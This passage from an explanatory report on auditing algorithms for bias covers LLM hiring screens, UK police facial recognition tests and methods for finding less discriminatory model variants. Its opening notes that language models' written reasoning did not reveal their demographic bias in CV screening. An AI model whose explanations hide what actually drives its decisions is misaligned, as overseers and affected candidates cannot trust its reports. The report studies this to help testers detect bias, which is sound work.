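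Whenever the bias appeared, it favoured Black candidates over white ones and women over men. A test that looked only for discrimination against Black or female applicants would have missed it. Models also became biased when the only clue to a candidate's demographic group was indirect, such as their college. The models' written reasoning did not reveal the bias, so testers cannot rely on a model's explanations to detect it.

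The gap between two groups' invitation rates can grow when a model is more selective, even if the scores stay the same. Suppose the two groups' scores follow normal curves whose averages differ by a fifth of a standard deviation. If the prompt is lenient enough that the model invites 98% of the lower-scoring group, it invites 98.8% of the other, a gap of less than one point. If the model invites only 30% of the lower-scoring group, it invites 37% of the other, a gap of about seven points.

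Developers have since released newer models, so the 12% figure is weak evidence about those an employer would use now. An employer can still apply the method by running the same pairs of CVs through the exact prompt it plans to use, then removing one detail at a time to find which one creates the gap.

### The UK police face search

British police can compare a photograph of an unknown suspect, called a probe image, with custody photographs in the Police National Database. The database holds more than 19 million of these photographs, according to Wilding and Boffey's *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, an investigation for Liberty Investigates and the Guardian. The search software, made by Cognitec, was already in use when the National Physical Laboratory, the UK's national measurement institute, tested it for bias. The laboratory's *Facial Recognition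 Technologies* (2025) gives the results.

The laboratory used photographs of 401 people recruited through acting agencies and the police cadets, including 98 Asian, 111 Black and 168 white people. Photographers took custody-style portraits, smartphone pictures and ordinary digital photographs, and the participants took selfies, for a total of 3,914 images. The laboratory added one portrait of each participant to about 180,000 real custody photographs from London's Metropolitan Police. The custody photographs included about 30,000 images for each combination of sex and the three ethnic groups.

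The laboratory used the remaining 3,513 images to test whether the software could find each person in the database. Without a threshold, the software ranked the right person first in all but three searches. But without one, it also returns candidates for people who are not in the database, and these are always wrong. The laboratory therefore ran 3,914 more searches with the person's own portrait left out and counted how many returned a match above various thresholds.

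In the table below, the false negative rate is the share of searches that failed to return a person who was in the database. The false positive rate is the share of searches that returned a match for a person who was not in it.

| Threshold | False negative rate, everyone | False positive rate, everyone | White | Asian | Black | Black women | Black men |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 0.2% | 32.6% | 11.6% | 43.7% | 51.0% | 71.6% | 26.8% |
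| 0.75 | 0.5% | 13.1% | 2.4% | 18.6% | 23.7% | 38.5% | 6.2% |
| 0.80 | 1.0% | 2.7% | 0.04% | 4.0% | 5.5% | 9.9% | 0.4% |
| 0.85 | 2.6% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 0.2% | 0.6% | 1.2% | 0.0% |
| 0.90 | 8.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

At a threshold of 0.80, the false positive rate was 3.8% for women and 1.5% for men. These averages hide a larger gap between Black women (9.9%) and white women (0.1%). Among Asian people, men had a higher rate than women (5.3% versus 3.0%), though chance could explain this difference.

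### How far to trust the gaps

The difference between Black and white subjects at 0.80 is too large to be due to chance, but its exact size is much less certain. The test included only 60 Black women, so the margin of error on their false positive rate runs from about 5% to 15%. The 0.04% rate for white subjects appears to come from a single wrong match, because its standard error is as large as the rate itself. Wilding and Boffey report that, at certain settings, the system produced false positives for Black women almost 100 times as often as for white women. One or two more wrong matches for white women would have cut that ratio by half or more.

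The laboratory did not correct for running several tests, and concluded that it did not need to. A correction would not change the main findings on ethnicity, whose p-values were below 0.001. But the difference between all women and all men had a p-value of 0.025, and would not be statistically significant after a Bonferroni correction for the six main comparisons of false positive rates.

Some of the laboratory's criteria are also easy to meet. It would call a system equitable if the differences between groups were not statistically significant, or if they had no practical consequences for people. At 0.85, the difference between the rates for Black women (1.2%) and white women (zero) was too small to be significant in a test of this size.

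Image quality is one condition of real use that could change the results considerably. The photographers retook pictures that were out of focus, and the finished images had about 200 pixels between the eyes. The laboratory notes that poorer images can shift the scores, so police might need a different threshold for them. It did not test how blur, low resolution or steep camera angles affected each ethnic group, so its test does not show whether those conditions harm one group more. Futurescot's *Poor quality custody images risks facial recognition technology in Scotland* reports that the quality of uploaded custody photographs can also significantly affect searches of the same national database.

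The second is the size of the database. A database of 19 million photographs instead of 180,000 gives over 100 times as many chances of a wrong match. If each photograph carried the same small, independent chance, a false positive rate of 0.2% in the test would rise to about 19% in the full database, and a rate of 2.7% to about 94%. This is only a rough guide, since the real database is not balanced by sex and ethnicity as the test set was, but it shows that police cannot simply choose the threshold that looked best in the laboratory.

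### The threshold as a variant

Each row of the table describes a different variant. Raising the threshold from 0.70 to 0.85 cuts the gap in false positive rates between Black and white subjects from 39 points to under one. The false negative rate rises by only 2.4 points.

The ratio between the two groups, however, is much larger at 0.80. The Black rate is about four times the white rate at 0.70 and well over 100 times the white rate at 0.80. An auditor who looked only at ratios would prefer 0.70, even though half of all searches for Black people outside the database would return a wrong match at that setting.

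Raising the threshold further, to 0.90, eliminates false positives in the test but creates a gap in false negatives. The software then misses 13.1% of Black subjects, 8.7% of white subjects and 2.1% of Asian subjects. Whether that gap matters depends on how the software is used. Missing a suspect does not harm the suspect, though it might harm the victim of the crime. If police were trying to identify an injured person, a missed match would harm that person.

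False positives in these searches mainly affect people whose custody photographs are in the database, because a wrong match can make one of them a suspect. Most wrong candidates belong to the same demographic group as the person in the probe image, so the false positive rate for searches of Black women is a reasonable guide to the risk for Black women in the database.

### The replacement algorithm

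The Home Office, the government department responsible for policing, chose an algorithm from the company Idemia to replace Cognitec's. The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Idemia Facial Recognition Algorithm* (2025) reports that, on the same images, the algorithm ranked the right person first in all 3,513 searches. It also returned no wrong matches at any threshold from 3052 to 3981 on its own scoring scale, so there were no differences between groups.

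A perfect result does not show how the algorithm fails when conditions get harder. The laboratory therefore also tested thresholds low enough to produce some errors. We can compare the two companies' algorithms at settings with similar overall false positive rates, although their scores are not comparable.

| False positive rate | Cognitec at 0.80 | Idemia at 2212 |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 2.7% | 2.0% |
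| White | 0.04% | 1.5% |
| Asian | 4.0% | 2.4% |
| Black | 5.5% | 2.4% |
| Black women | 9.9% | 3.8% |
| Black men | 0.4% | 0.8% |

Idemia's errors were spread far more evenly across groups, and the differences at this setting were not statistically significant. Some gaps appeared at more extreme settings. At a threshold where the algorithm found 95% of people overall, it found 95.3% of Black men but 90.2% of Black women.

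The evidence favours Idemia but does not show that its algorithm will make no errors in use. The safe range of thresholds comes from this test, in which the highest score for a wrong match was 3051 and the lowest for a right one was 3981. Blurred probe images would probably lower the scores of right matches, and a larger database would probably raise the highest scores of wrong ones, so the range could shrink or disappear. The test also included few people in each group. About 590 searches of Black women produced no wrong matches, but the true rate of wrong matches could still be as high as about 0.5%, or higher because the searches came from only 60 women.

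### Raising the threshold and lowering it again

The Home Office published the results in December 2025, but according to Wilding and Boffey, police chiefs had learned in September 2024 that the system was more likely to suggest wrong matches for women, Black people and people aged 40 and under. The National Police Chiefs' Council, which coordinates police forces, ordered a higher threshold. It reversed the decision the following month, after forces complained that the system was producing fewer leads. The share of searches returning a possible match had fallen from 56% to 14%.

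According to the council's documents, the higher threshold significantly reduced the effect of the bias by race, age and sex, but had a "significant negative impact on operational effectiveness". Forces complained that a once effective tactic now gave results of limited benefit. Ministers learned of the bias in October 2024, according to Parallel Parliament's *Police*, a collection of parliamentary material.

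The drop from 56% to 14% does not show how much useful information the police lost, because the published figures fit both a small loss and a large one. Suppose that, out of every 100 searches, 56 returned a match at the lower threshold and 15 of those included the right person. The higher threshold could then have kept 13 of the 15 while removing nearly all the wrong matches. But if 50 of the 56 had included the right person, the higher threshold would have lost at least 36 correct leads.

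The laboratory test supports the first interpretation, because raising the threshold from 0.70 to 0.85 removed many wrong matches and few right ones. But police images are often worse than the laboratory's, which supports the second. The police could have settled the question by following up a sample of searches and counting the right and wrong matches at each threshold, for each group and level of image quality.

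Pete Fussey, a former independent reviewer of the Metropolitan Police's facial recognition, told Wilding and Boffey that convenience was a weak argument for overriding fundamental rights and that wrong matches also waste police resources. William Webster, the UK's biometrics and surveillance camera commissioner, called for research on bias to reach regulators promptly. The data protection regulator, the ICO, had only just heard about the problem. In its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025), a deputy commissioner called this disappointing, given the ICO's regular contact with the Home Office and police.

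The Home Office replied that trained officers review every result before anyone acts on it. Its *Summary accuracy and equitability evaluation of Cognitec FaceVACS-DBScan ID v5.5* expresses confidence that training and operational practices protect the public from the bias. The Home Office also told Wilding and Boffey that the replacement had no statistically significant bias, which is true at some thresholds but not all. Police forces had reported no wrongful arrests from these searches by November 2025. Nobody knows how many people had been questioned because of a wrong match. The Home Office and police chiefs refused to disclose the threshold then in use.

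### What officers do with a match

The laboratory did not test the officers' review, although the Home Office's defence depends on it. Even a good review may leave the disparity in place. If officers rejected 90% of wrong matches for every group, the false positive rates at 0.80 would fall from 9.9% to about 1% for Black women and from 0.4% to 0.04% for Black men. Far fewer people would be harmed, but Black women would still be about 25 times as likely as Black men to be affected. Testers could give officers candidate lists that do not include the right person and compare how often they accept a match in each group, to find out whether their review reduces the disparity or adds to it.

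The government asked the police inspectorate, HMICFRS, to examine how forces use these searches and whether the bias had affected people. The inspectors published their report on 11 November 2026. According to passages quoted in a news summary, Bot Mutiny's *UK Facial Recognition Wrongful Arrest Risk, HMICFRS* (2026), some investigators did not know that a match was intelligence rather than evidence, and some made too few further enquiries before acting. In a small number of cases, officers relied so heavily on a match that they took inappropriate action.

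These findings weaken the claim that human review protects the public, though they do not show how often it fails. The inspectors also found that users had uploaded blurred images and images with several faces, which the laboratory had not tested. The police lead on facial recognition, Ben Russell, said forces remained committed to using the technology ethically and proportionately. A week before the inspectors reported, the Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026) announced plans for new safeguards and an independent watchdog.

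British police made 291,341 retrospective searches in the year to March 2026, and 74% returned at least one possible match, according to *Facial recognition technology* (2026), an article by CaraComp, which sells face-comparison software. That share is higher than the 56% that police chiefs recorded before they raised the threshold. The two figures may cover different kinds of search, so the increase does not prove that forces have lowered the threshold further.

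Bias can also enter when officers choose whose face to search for. The laboratory estimated who would appear as the top wrong match, at a threshold of 0.70, if police searched for the same mix of people as they arrest. Black women made up about 1% of the arrests it used but 9% of the estimated wrong matches. If police searched for equal numbers from all six groups, Black women would make up 37% of the wrong matches. The laboratory concluded that the mix of people searched for can matter more than the algorithm's bias.

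South Wales Police uses a different algorithm, NeoFace, which lets officers photograph someone on the street and check the face against police databases. Ethnic minority people made up 24% of the people officers chose to scan in 2025, compared with about 7% of the local population and 11% of people arrested, according to Bot Mutiny's *South Wales Police Face Scans* (2026). The force acknowledged concerns about disproportionality and is reviewing its approach. Given those shares of scans and population, even an algorithm with the same error rates for every group would produce about four times as many wrong matches per ethnic minority resident as per white resident.

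## Producing alternative versions of a model

An organisation whose model shows too large a gap between groups needs other versions to compare it with. Changing the threshold produces one immediately, but the model still ranks people in the same order. The methods below change the ranking and are listed roughly from least to most demanding.

| Method | Work involved | Group data used in training |
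|---|---|---|
| New seeds or training samples | Tens to thousands of automatic training runs | None |
| New settings | Tens to thousands of automatic training runs | None |
| Dropping one feature at a time | One run per feature | None |
| Comparing model families | A few runs, with separate preparation for each family | None |
| Reweighting the training data | One or a few runs | Group of each training case |
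| Fairness penalty or constraint | One run per strength tried, and a modified training program | Group of each training case |
| Exact search | Minutes to hours of specialised computation, for simple models only | Group of each training case |

Every method requires group data for the test cases, because developers cannot otherwise measure the gap between groups. But the finished models can make decisions without data on an applicant's group. Setting a separate threshold for each group does require that data, and it means treating people with the same score differently.

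### Retraining with new seeds and samples

The simplest way to produce alternative versions is to keep the features and settings fixed, train the model many times and compare the results. For a random forest, which takes a vote among many partly random decision trees, changing the random seed is enough to produce different versions. Logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum of features into a probability, usually gives almost the same model with any seed, so developers vary the training cases instead. They draw a sample as large as the original dataset but allow repeats, which leaves out about 37% of the cases each time. If one training run takes ten minutes, 100 versions take about 17 hours on one computer.

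Laufer and colleagues tried this on two public datasets. Adult contains US census records for an income task like the one described earlier, and German Credit contains 1,000 loan applicants. For each method, the researchers trained 10,000 versions, drew 100 at random, picked the one with the smallest selection-rate gap on one set of held-out data and measured it on another. These are the average changes on Adult, compared with the average of the 100 versions. (Utility, their measure of performance, rises with correct selections and falls with wrong ones.)

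| Model | What varied | Change in gap | Change in utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | Training sample | −4.5 points | −1.1 points |
| Logistic regression | Training sample | −1.7 points | −1.9 points |
| Random forest | Training sample | −1.0 points | +1.2 points |
| Random forest | Seed | −0.6 points | +1.3 points |

The random forest became slightly fairer and slightly more useful. On German Credit, none of the changes was statistically significant, probably because the dataset is small and the original gap was already narrow. The researchers drew a set of 100 versions 2,000 times, but always used the same test data. The significant results on Adult therefore show that the search reliably helped on those test cases, but the gains could differ on others.

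### Changing settings and features

Settings control how a training program works, such as how many questions a decision tree may use or how strongly the program penalizes large weights. Five settings with four values each give 1,024 combinations. Developers often train all of them, or a random selection, to improve accuracy, so recording the gap for each version takes little extra work.

Dropping features is also straightforward. The developer retrains the model without the first feature, notes the change in accuracy and in the gap, then puts the feature back and does the same with the next one. A model with 15 features, like Amsterdam's, needs 15 runs. Dropping each pair takes another 105 runs, and trying every subset takes 32,767 in total.

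Removing one feature at a time can miss features that stand in for each other. If postcode and distance to the nearest branch carry the same information about group membership, dropping only one may change nothing, even if dropping both narrows the gap. Gillis, Meursault and Ustun (2024) argue in *Operationalizing the Search for Less Discriminatory Alternatives in Fair Lending* that such feature-by-feature methods are unlikely to find alternatives in complex models or to rule them out.

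Redefining a feature can work better than removing it. Gillis and colleagues give the example of gross income, which can disadvantage older applicants because it ignores differences in tax rates. A lender can keep income in the model but give more weight to untaxed income, which is worth more to the borrower than the same amount of taxed income.

### Comparing model families

Most searches start from one type of model and adjust it. In *Selecting for Less Discriminatory Algorithms*, Samad, Akinwumi and colleagues (2025) propose comparing several types first, a step that organisations with limited resources can manage. They call this a horizontal search. They trained five types of model on US mortgage applications from 2021 and measured the gaps between Black and non-Hispanic white applicants in percentage points.

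| Family | False negative rate gap | False positive rate gap | False discovery rate gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 6 | 10 | 18 |
| Nearest neighbours (copies the majority of the five most similar cases) | 5 | 4 | 19 |
| Single decision tree | 11 | 17 | 14 |
| Naive Bayes (treats features as unrelated to each other) | 14 | 5 | 18 |
| Random forest | 24 | 43 | 3 |

The random forest had the largest gaps on two measures and the smallest on the third, so which family looks fairest depends on the measure. It was also the most accurate, with a median accuracy just above 67%. Laufer and colleagues found a similar pattern on their two datasets, where the random forest had both the highest utility and the largest selection-rate gap of the three families they tried.

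These mortgage results are better evidence that model families differ than evidence of which family a lender should use. The public records contain no repayment outcomes, so the models predicted whether lenders had approved each application. Samad and colleagues assumed that every approved borrower would repay and every refused applicant would default. A model would therefore be marked wrong for approving a creditworthy applicant whom a lender had refused. The study also used fixed settings for each family, so some of the differences may come from the settings. Training several versions of each family with different settings would help separate the effect of the family from the effect of the settings.

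The effect of a feature can also depend on the model family. Including race generally reduced refusals of Black applicants in the random forest, decision tree and naive Bayes models, but had little effect on the accuracy of logistic regression.

### Reweighting the training data

The methods so far produce variants without regard to fairness and leave the developer to find a good one among them. Reweighting aims at the gap directly by making some training cases count more than others. A common scheme gives each combination of group and outcome this weight:

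weight = number of cases expected if group and outcome were unrelated / actual number of cases

For the 300 welfare applications used earlier, the weights are:

| | Actual cases | Expected cases | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A, overpayment | 40 | 53.3 | 1.33 |
| Group A, no overpayment | 160 | 146.7 | 0.92 |
| Group B, overpayment | 40 | 26.7 | 0.67 |
| Group B, no overpayment | 60 | 73.3 | 1.22 |

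After weighting, overpayments make up 26.7% of both groups, so the training program is less likely to treat signs of membership in group B as signs of risk. The method works with any program that accepts weights and usually takes one extra run. Amsterdam's developers also reweighted their training data.

Reweighting does not guarantee a gap of any particular size, because the gap still depends on how the model uses the features. It also changes what the scores mean. If the difference in base rates is real, a model trained on the weighted data may underestimate risk in group B and overestimate it in group A.

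### Adding a fairness penalty or constraint

A developer can have the training program minimise prediction error plus a penalty for unequal treatment:

quantity to minimise = error + μ × gap

The number μ sets how much the gap matters. Suppose one model has an error rate of 20% and a gap of 12 points, and another has an error rate of 21% and a gap of 4 points. The program chooses the first when μ is below 0.125 and the second when it is above. Developers usually train a version at each of several values of μ and compare them. They can instead set a constraint, such as a gap of at most five points, and have the program find the most accurate model that meets it.

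Samad and colleagues point out that methods applied during training can balance fairness and accuracy better than changes made before or after it, but they require access to the training program and often work with only one type of model. They also report earlier results from a penalty-like technique that makes score distributions more similar across groups. In mortgage models, the technique cut racial disparities in loan approvals by 13% without reducing accuracy.

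Most programs that reduce the gap in selection rates between groups do so by making small changes to the model's weights. A small change usually flips no decisions, so the gap stays the same and can't be used to work out which changes would reduce it. Developers therefore use a smoother substitute, such as the difference in average scores, but this can be misleading. Suppose half of group A scores 0.4 and half scores 0.6, while 90% of group B scores 0.52 and 10% scores 0.32. Both groups average 0.5, but a threshold of 0.5 selects 50% of group A and 90% of group B.

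### Exact search for simple models

A penalty may fail to produce a fairer model because of the substitute measure it uses, rather than because no fairer model exists. Exact methods avoid this problem by counting actual decisions. For the simplest models, a computer can check every possibility. A scorecard that gives each of 10 yes-or-no features a weight of −1, 0 or 1 has only 59,049 possible sets of weights. With 30 features there are about 206 trillion, so developers need a method that does not check them one by one.

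Gillis and colleagues use integer programming, which finds the best solution when some quantities must be whole numbers. Their method covers linear models, which approve an applicant if a weighted sum of features is high enough. For each applicant in the data, the program has a variable that equals 1 if the model makes a mistake and 0 otherwise. A solver then looks for the weights that give the smallest gap between groups while keeping the overall false negative and false positive rates no higher than those of the current model.

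Limiting both the false negative rate and the false positive rate is stricter than limiting total errors. If a default costs a lender three times what it earns on a repaid loan, replacing wrongful refusals (false negatives) with the same number of wrongful approvals (false positives) would lose money without changing accuracy.

The solver saves time by ruling out whole ranges of weights that cannot beat the best model found so far. It also calculates a lower bound on the gap for any linear model on those data. For example, if the current model has a gap of 12 points, the best model found has a gap of 5 and the lower bound is 3, then a linear model fairer than the current one exists, but none can have a gap below 3 points. When the best gap equals the lower bound, the solver has proved that its answer is the best possible. It can also prove when no linear model within the error limits can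 improve on the current gap.

The researchers ran 18 searches, using three datasets, two types of original model (logistic regression and random forest) and three lending conditions. The datasets covered 10,459 applicants from the credit-scoring company FICO, the 1,000 German applicants, and 32,561 people in a version of the income task. The researchers compared people with short and full credit histories in the FICO data, and men with women in the other two datasets. In 14 searches, the solver proved within its one-hour limit that it had found the best linear model.

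They used 60% of each dataset to train the original model, 20% to search for an alternative and 20% to test it. These are the results for logistic regression under ordinary lending conditions:

| | FICO | German Credit | Income |
|---|---|---|---|
| False negative gap in search data | 13.9 → 3.3 points | 12.3 → 0 points | 0.9 → 0 points |
| False negative gap in test data | 10.2 → 2.3 points | 6.9 → 4.7 points | 4.7 → 4.3 points |
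| False positive rate in test data | 11.6% → 12.6% | 34.4% → 62.3% | 1.2% → 1.1% |

The gap narrowed on the test data in 15 of the 18 searches, which Gillis and colleagues take as evidence that the improvements generalise. However, the error limits often did not hold. In all 12 searches on the FICO and German data, the alternative had a higher false positive rate on the test data than the original model. In the German example above, the alternative approved 62% of the people who would default, compared with 34% for the original. The solver had 56 features but only about 200 applicants in that example, so it could fit the weights to those particular people. A lender could reasonably reject such a model. Gillis and colleagues advise treating an alternative as a reason to revisit the model's development, not as a model to adopt.

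A proof that no alternative exists covers only linear models with the given features and target, on the data used in the search. A non-linear model or a new feature might still do better.

### How much room there is in principle

Laufer and colleagues calculate a limit that applies to every type of model. They define a model's utility as

U = TPR − λ × FPR

where TPR is the true positive rate, FPR is the false positive rate and λ (lambda) is the weight given to false positives. A perfect model has a utility of 1. The theorem states that a rule with equal selection rates and at least the same utility exists if, and only if, the current model's utility is no higher than

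U* = 1 − min[n₁/n₊, λn₂/n₋] × (BR₁ − BR₂)

Group 1 is the one with the higher base rate. The two groups have sizes n₁ and n₂ and base rates BR₁ and BR₂. Across both groups, n₊ people have the outcome and n₋ do not. "Min" means the smaller of the two numbers in brackets.

For two groups of 500 with base rates of 0.6 and 0.4, n₊ and n₋ are both 500. If λ is 1, U* = 1 − min[1, 1] × 0.2, or 0.8. To see why, start with a perfect rule, which selects 300 people in group 1 and 200 in group 2. There are two ways to equalise the selection rates:

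- Leave out 100 people in group 1 who have the outcome, which lowers the true positive rate by 100/500, or 0.2.
- Select 100 people in group 2 who do not have the outcome, which raises the false positive rate by 100/500, or 0.2.

The formula uses whichever option has the smaller loss, and here the losses are equal. A utility of 0.8 corresponds to 90% accuracy in this example, so any less accurate model has, at least in principle, an equally useful alternative with no gap. Above that limit, some gap is unavoidable, but it may still be possible to narrow it. At a utility of 0.9, the smallest possible gap is 10 points.

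The way to close a gap that loses the least utility may not be acceptable. For the 300 welfare applications, starting from a perfect rule, equalizing selection rates with the smaller loss of utility means flagging 40 people in group A who were not overpaid. An office whose main aim is to avoid investigating honest claimants would not want that, even though U* is 0.82 and the model's utility is 0.59, which seems to leave plenty of room for improvement.

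The theorem also counts every possible decision rule, including rules that no model could apply using applicants' features. If two applicants have identical records and only one would repay, a real model cannot tell them apart, but the theorem includes a rule that approves only the one who would repay. It also allows decisions by lottery, which Gillis and colleagues oppose in lending because a refused applicant could keep applying until approved. The theorem therefore does not show that a lender could have built a fairer model.

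### Why the best rule is hard to find

Laufer and colleagues also prove that deciding whether a less discriminatory rule exists is NP-hard, even for someone who knows the true probability of the outcome for every combination of features. No known method is guaranteed to solve all large problems of this kind quickly. This one is hard because people with identical features must receive the same decision, so a rule can only change the decision for all of them together. Closing a gap exactly can be like choosing from piles of 14, 23, 38 and many other sizes to get a total of exactly 97. With 50 piles, there are about a thousand trillion combinations.

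Finding a rule almost as fair as the best one is much easier than finding the best one. The researchers show that a company with the same complete information can do this efficiently. If an alternative has to be better by some minimum amount to count, the difficulty of finding the very best rule is a weak excuse for not searching. In practice, a company has only a sample of past cases, so it also has to estimate the probabilities.

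NP-hard problems are often solvable at useful sizes. Vidal and Ferry (2026) write in *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* that better algorithms and hardware have made leading integer-programming solvers between a thousand and a million times faster than in the early 2000s. They still regard scale as an important obstacle.

### A random draw and the fairest model

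Dai, Ravishankar and colleagues, in *Be Intentional About Fairness!*, measured what an organisation loses by picking an accurate model without looking at fairness. They began with the most accurate possible rule, which selects everyone whose probability of the outcome is above one half, and considered every way of switching individual decisions. The cost in accuracy is

accuracy lost = sum of |2p − 1| over the people switched / N

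where p is a person's probability of having the outcome and N is the total number of people. Borderline cases cost very little to switch. Approving an applicant with a 55% chance of repaying is right 55% of the time, and refusing is right 45% of the time, so the switch adds only 0.1 expected errors. Among 1,000 applicants, an accuracy loss of half a percentage point allows 50 such switches. If all 50 are refusals in a group of 500 that has the higher approval rate, the gap shrinks by 10 points.

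A random draw from the Rashomon set also switches many borderline decisions, but some switches narrow the selection-rate gap and others widen it, so their effects largely cancel out. To find the fairest rule, the researchers instead switched only decisions that narrowed the gap, choosing those that reduced performance least. This is fast even for large datasets, because every such switch within a group narrows the gap by the same amount.

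They tested both approaches on German Credit, 46,443 records from Adult and 184,308 records from Health, a dataset of patients. A deliberate search removed the selection-rate gap entirely and lowered accuracy by less than half a percentage point on German Credit and Health, and by slightly more than two points on Adult. On German Credit, the fairest 2.5% of random draws reduced the gap by at least 46%, but they were allowed to lose two points of accuracy, more than four times what the search lost. The chance that forty draws include one that good is about 64%.

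Random draws from all possible rules helped little on the Health dataset. One likely reason is that the dataset is large, and chance differences between groups shrink as the number of people grows. Drawing only from logistic regressions, with different settings and splits of the training data, worked better. This is encouraging for organisations that cannot use group membership in training, because they normally search within one family of models.

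The results overstate what a developer could achieve with a trained model. The fairest rule switches individual decisions, using each person's group to determine the direction. The researchers also had to estimate the probabilities, although a second estimation method gave similar results. Laufer and colleagues' retraining experiments, which produced much smaller gains, better show what a simple search achieves.

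The study also implies that the Rashomon set grows very quickly as the performance tolerance increases, which gives an organisation more chances to find a fair model. With large datasets, however, nearly all models in the set perform worse than the best model by almost the full tolerance, so an organisation that accepts a loss of two percentage points and draws a model at random should expect to lose about two points.

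### Testing whether a better alternative exists

Retraining can miss a fairer model that exists, and exact search covers only simple models. *Inference for an Algorithmic Fairness-Accuracy Frontier* (Liu and Molinari, 2024) first proposed a statistical test that estimates the best results any rule using the recorded features could achieve, without requiring the tester to build a competing model. Unlike the U* theorem, the test excludes rules that would need to know each person's outcome.

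Liu and colleagues extended the test in October 2026 to cases where some outcomes are missing. They describe a model by its error rate for each of the two groups and its fairness gap. A better alternative must be at least as good on all three measures and better on at least one. For instance, if the current model has error rates of 20% and 24% and a selection-rate gap of 8 percentage points, an alternative with error rates of 20% and 23% and a gap of 6 points would qualify.

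The test combines the three numbers into a single loss, using many sets of weights. For each set, the lowest possible loss is fairly easy to estimate, because the best rule makes the decision with the lower loss for each combination of features. If the current model has the lowest possible loss under some set of weights, no other rule can improve on all three numbers. If its loss is above the minimum under every set, by more than chance would explain, the test rejects the claim that no better alternative exists.

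Rejecting the null hypothesis does not necessarily mean that the organisation could reduce discrimination, because under this definition a rule that is more accurate for one group but leaves the gap unchanged also counts as a less discriminatory alternative. Failing to reject it is weak evidence that no alternative exists, especially in a small sample.

The test requires outcomes and group membership for a sample of people. Where outcomes are unknown, it relies on the missing-at-random assumption described earlier. The method also weights cases at random to make its error rates predictable, so a borderline result could change on a rerun with new weights. Liu and colleagues are still developing the software and have not yet published applications to real data.

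Until then, an organisation can use a simpler approach. It splits its data, searches for a better model on one part, and tests on the other whether that model is as accurate and has a smaller gap. Liu and colleagues cite a formal version of this test, which Auerbach and colleagues published in 2024 for cases where all outcomes are known. The approach's success depends on how good the search is, but a positive result gives the organisation an actual model to examine.

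## Choosing a version without selecting on chance

If a developer tests 50 variants and chooses the one with the smallest gap between groups, that variant may really treat the groups more alike, or its gap may look small because of who happened to be in the test sample. The developer cannot tell which from the measurement used to choose the variant, so the final measurement has to use data that played no part in the choice.

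### The selection procedure

1. Before seeing any results, fix the fairness measure, the largest acceptable gap, the performance tolerance and a rule for breaking ties.
2. Divide the data into a training set, a validation set for comparing variants, and held-out data that nobody looks at yet.
3. Train the variants, measure each on the validation set and discard those outside the tolerance.
4. Plot the rest by performance and gap, and discard any variant that another one beats on both.
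5. Choose among the remaining variants, still using only the validation set.
6. Measure the chosen variant once on the held-out data and report that result.

Suppose a welfare office will accept a loss of up to one percentage point of accuracy, and its validation results are as follows:

| Variant | Accuracy | False positive rate, group A | False positive rate, group B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
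| 1 (current model) | 82.0% | 12.5% | 25.0% | 12.5 points |
| 2 | 81.8% | 12.0% | 21.0% | 9.0 points |
| 3 | 81.4% | 12.5% | 20.0% | 7.5 points |
| 4 | 81.2% | 16.0% | 25.5% | 9.5 points |
| 5 | 79.9% | 13.0% | 16.0% | 3.0 points |
| 6 | 81.5% | 18.5% | 25.5% | 7.0 points |

The office can drop variant 5, which is outside the tolerance, and variant 4, which is less accurate than variant 2 and has a larger gap. On the plot, variant 6 is more accurate than variant 3 and has a smaller gap, but it narrows the gap by wrongly flagging more people in group A and does not help group B. The office can rule out such variants by requiring in advance that no group's false positive rate rises. That leaves variants 2 and 3 and the current model.

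*Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Toward Fairness Without Harm from Vision to LVLMs* (2026) compared similar rules on image datasets. One rule favoured models that performed well for every group, and another favoured models with a smaller gap and no significant harm to performance. The second rule produced smaller gaps on several datasets, but according to the study, a model chosen on validation data can still do worse than expected when the test data differ.

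The held-out data can serve this purpose only once. If the chosen variant fails and the office tests the runner-up on the same data, and then the next one, it is selecting on chance again. If each unacceptable variant had a 10% chance of passing by luck, five independent attempts would give a 41% chance that at least one passed. An office that wants a second attempt should either plan for it in advance and use a stricter test, or collect new data. It should also deploy the exact model it tested, because retraining on all the data produces a new variant with an unknown gap.

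### Setting the tolerance and breaking ties

A tolerance is easier to set in terms of consequences than in points of accuracy. If the office handles 20,000 applications a year, losing half a point of accuracy means 100 more mistakes. If these are all missed overpayments averaging €800, they cost €80,000. If the fairer variant also lowers the false positive rate in group B by five points, and the group has 6,000 honest claimants, the office would avoid 300 wrongful investigations. It could then decide whether avoiding each one is worth about €267.

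In their Catalan prison study, Singh and Castillo found that a tolerance of one percentage point from the best model was enough to find models whose error rates differed by no more than about five points between any two groups in the test data. This supports searching less than it seems to, because models of the same type trained without a fairness search already had average gaps of 2.5 points in false positive rates and 5.9 in false negative rates on those data. The search made a clearer difference on the training data, where the gap in false positive rates had been 30 points without it.

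A tolerance should also allow for measurement error. On 1,000 validation cases, an accuracy of 82% has a standard error (the typical size of a chance error) of 1.2 points. Comparing two variants on the same cases is more precise. If they disagree on 5% of the cases, the standard error of the difference is about 0.7 points, which is still too large to enforce a half-point tolerance reliably. With 10,000 cases, it would be about 0.2 points.

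It is safer to measure the accuracy tolerance from the current model than from the variant that scores highest, provided the office did not choose the current model on the same validation data. If 50 variants are equally accurate and each measurement has an independent error of half a point, the highest-scoring one will appear about 1.1 points more accurate than it is. A one-point tolerance measured from that score would exclude more than half of the others, even though they are just as accurate.

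Two variants are effectively tied when the difference between their gaps is within the margin of error. For variants 2 and 3, the difference is 1.5 points. If the validation set has 925 people without the outcome in each group, and the variants disagree on 5% of them, the standard error of that difference is about one point, so the office cannot be confident that variant 3 is fairer. It could break the tie by choosing the variant with the smaller worst-case gap in its stress tests, or the one staff can explain more easily. A difference can also be real but too small to matter, so Liu and colleagues design their test for a better alternative with practical significance in mind.

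### Why the winner looks better than it is

Suppose 50 variants all have a true gap of 10 points, and the validation set measures each one with an independent error of 2 points. An error of that size would arise with about 925 people without the outcome in each group and false positive rates of 20% and 30%. Some variants will appear to have gaps of 8 points and others 12. The smallest of the 50 will be about 5.5 points on average, because the lowest of 50 draws from a normal curve typically lies 2.25 standard deviations below the mean:

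10 − 2.25 × 2 = 5.5

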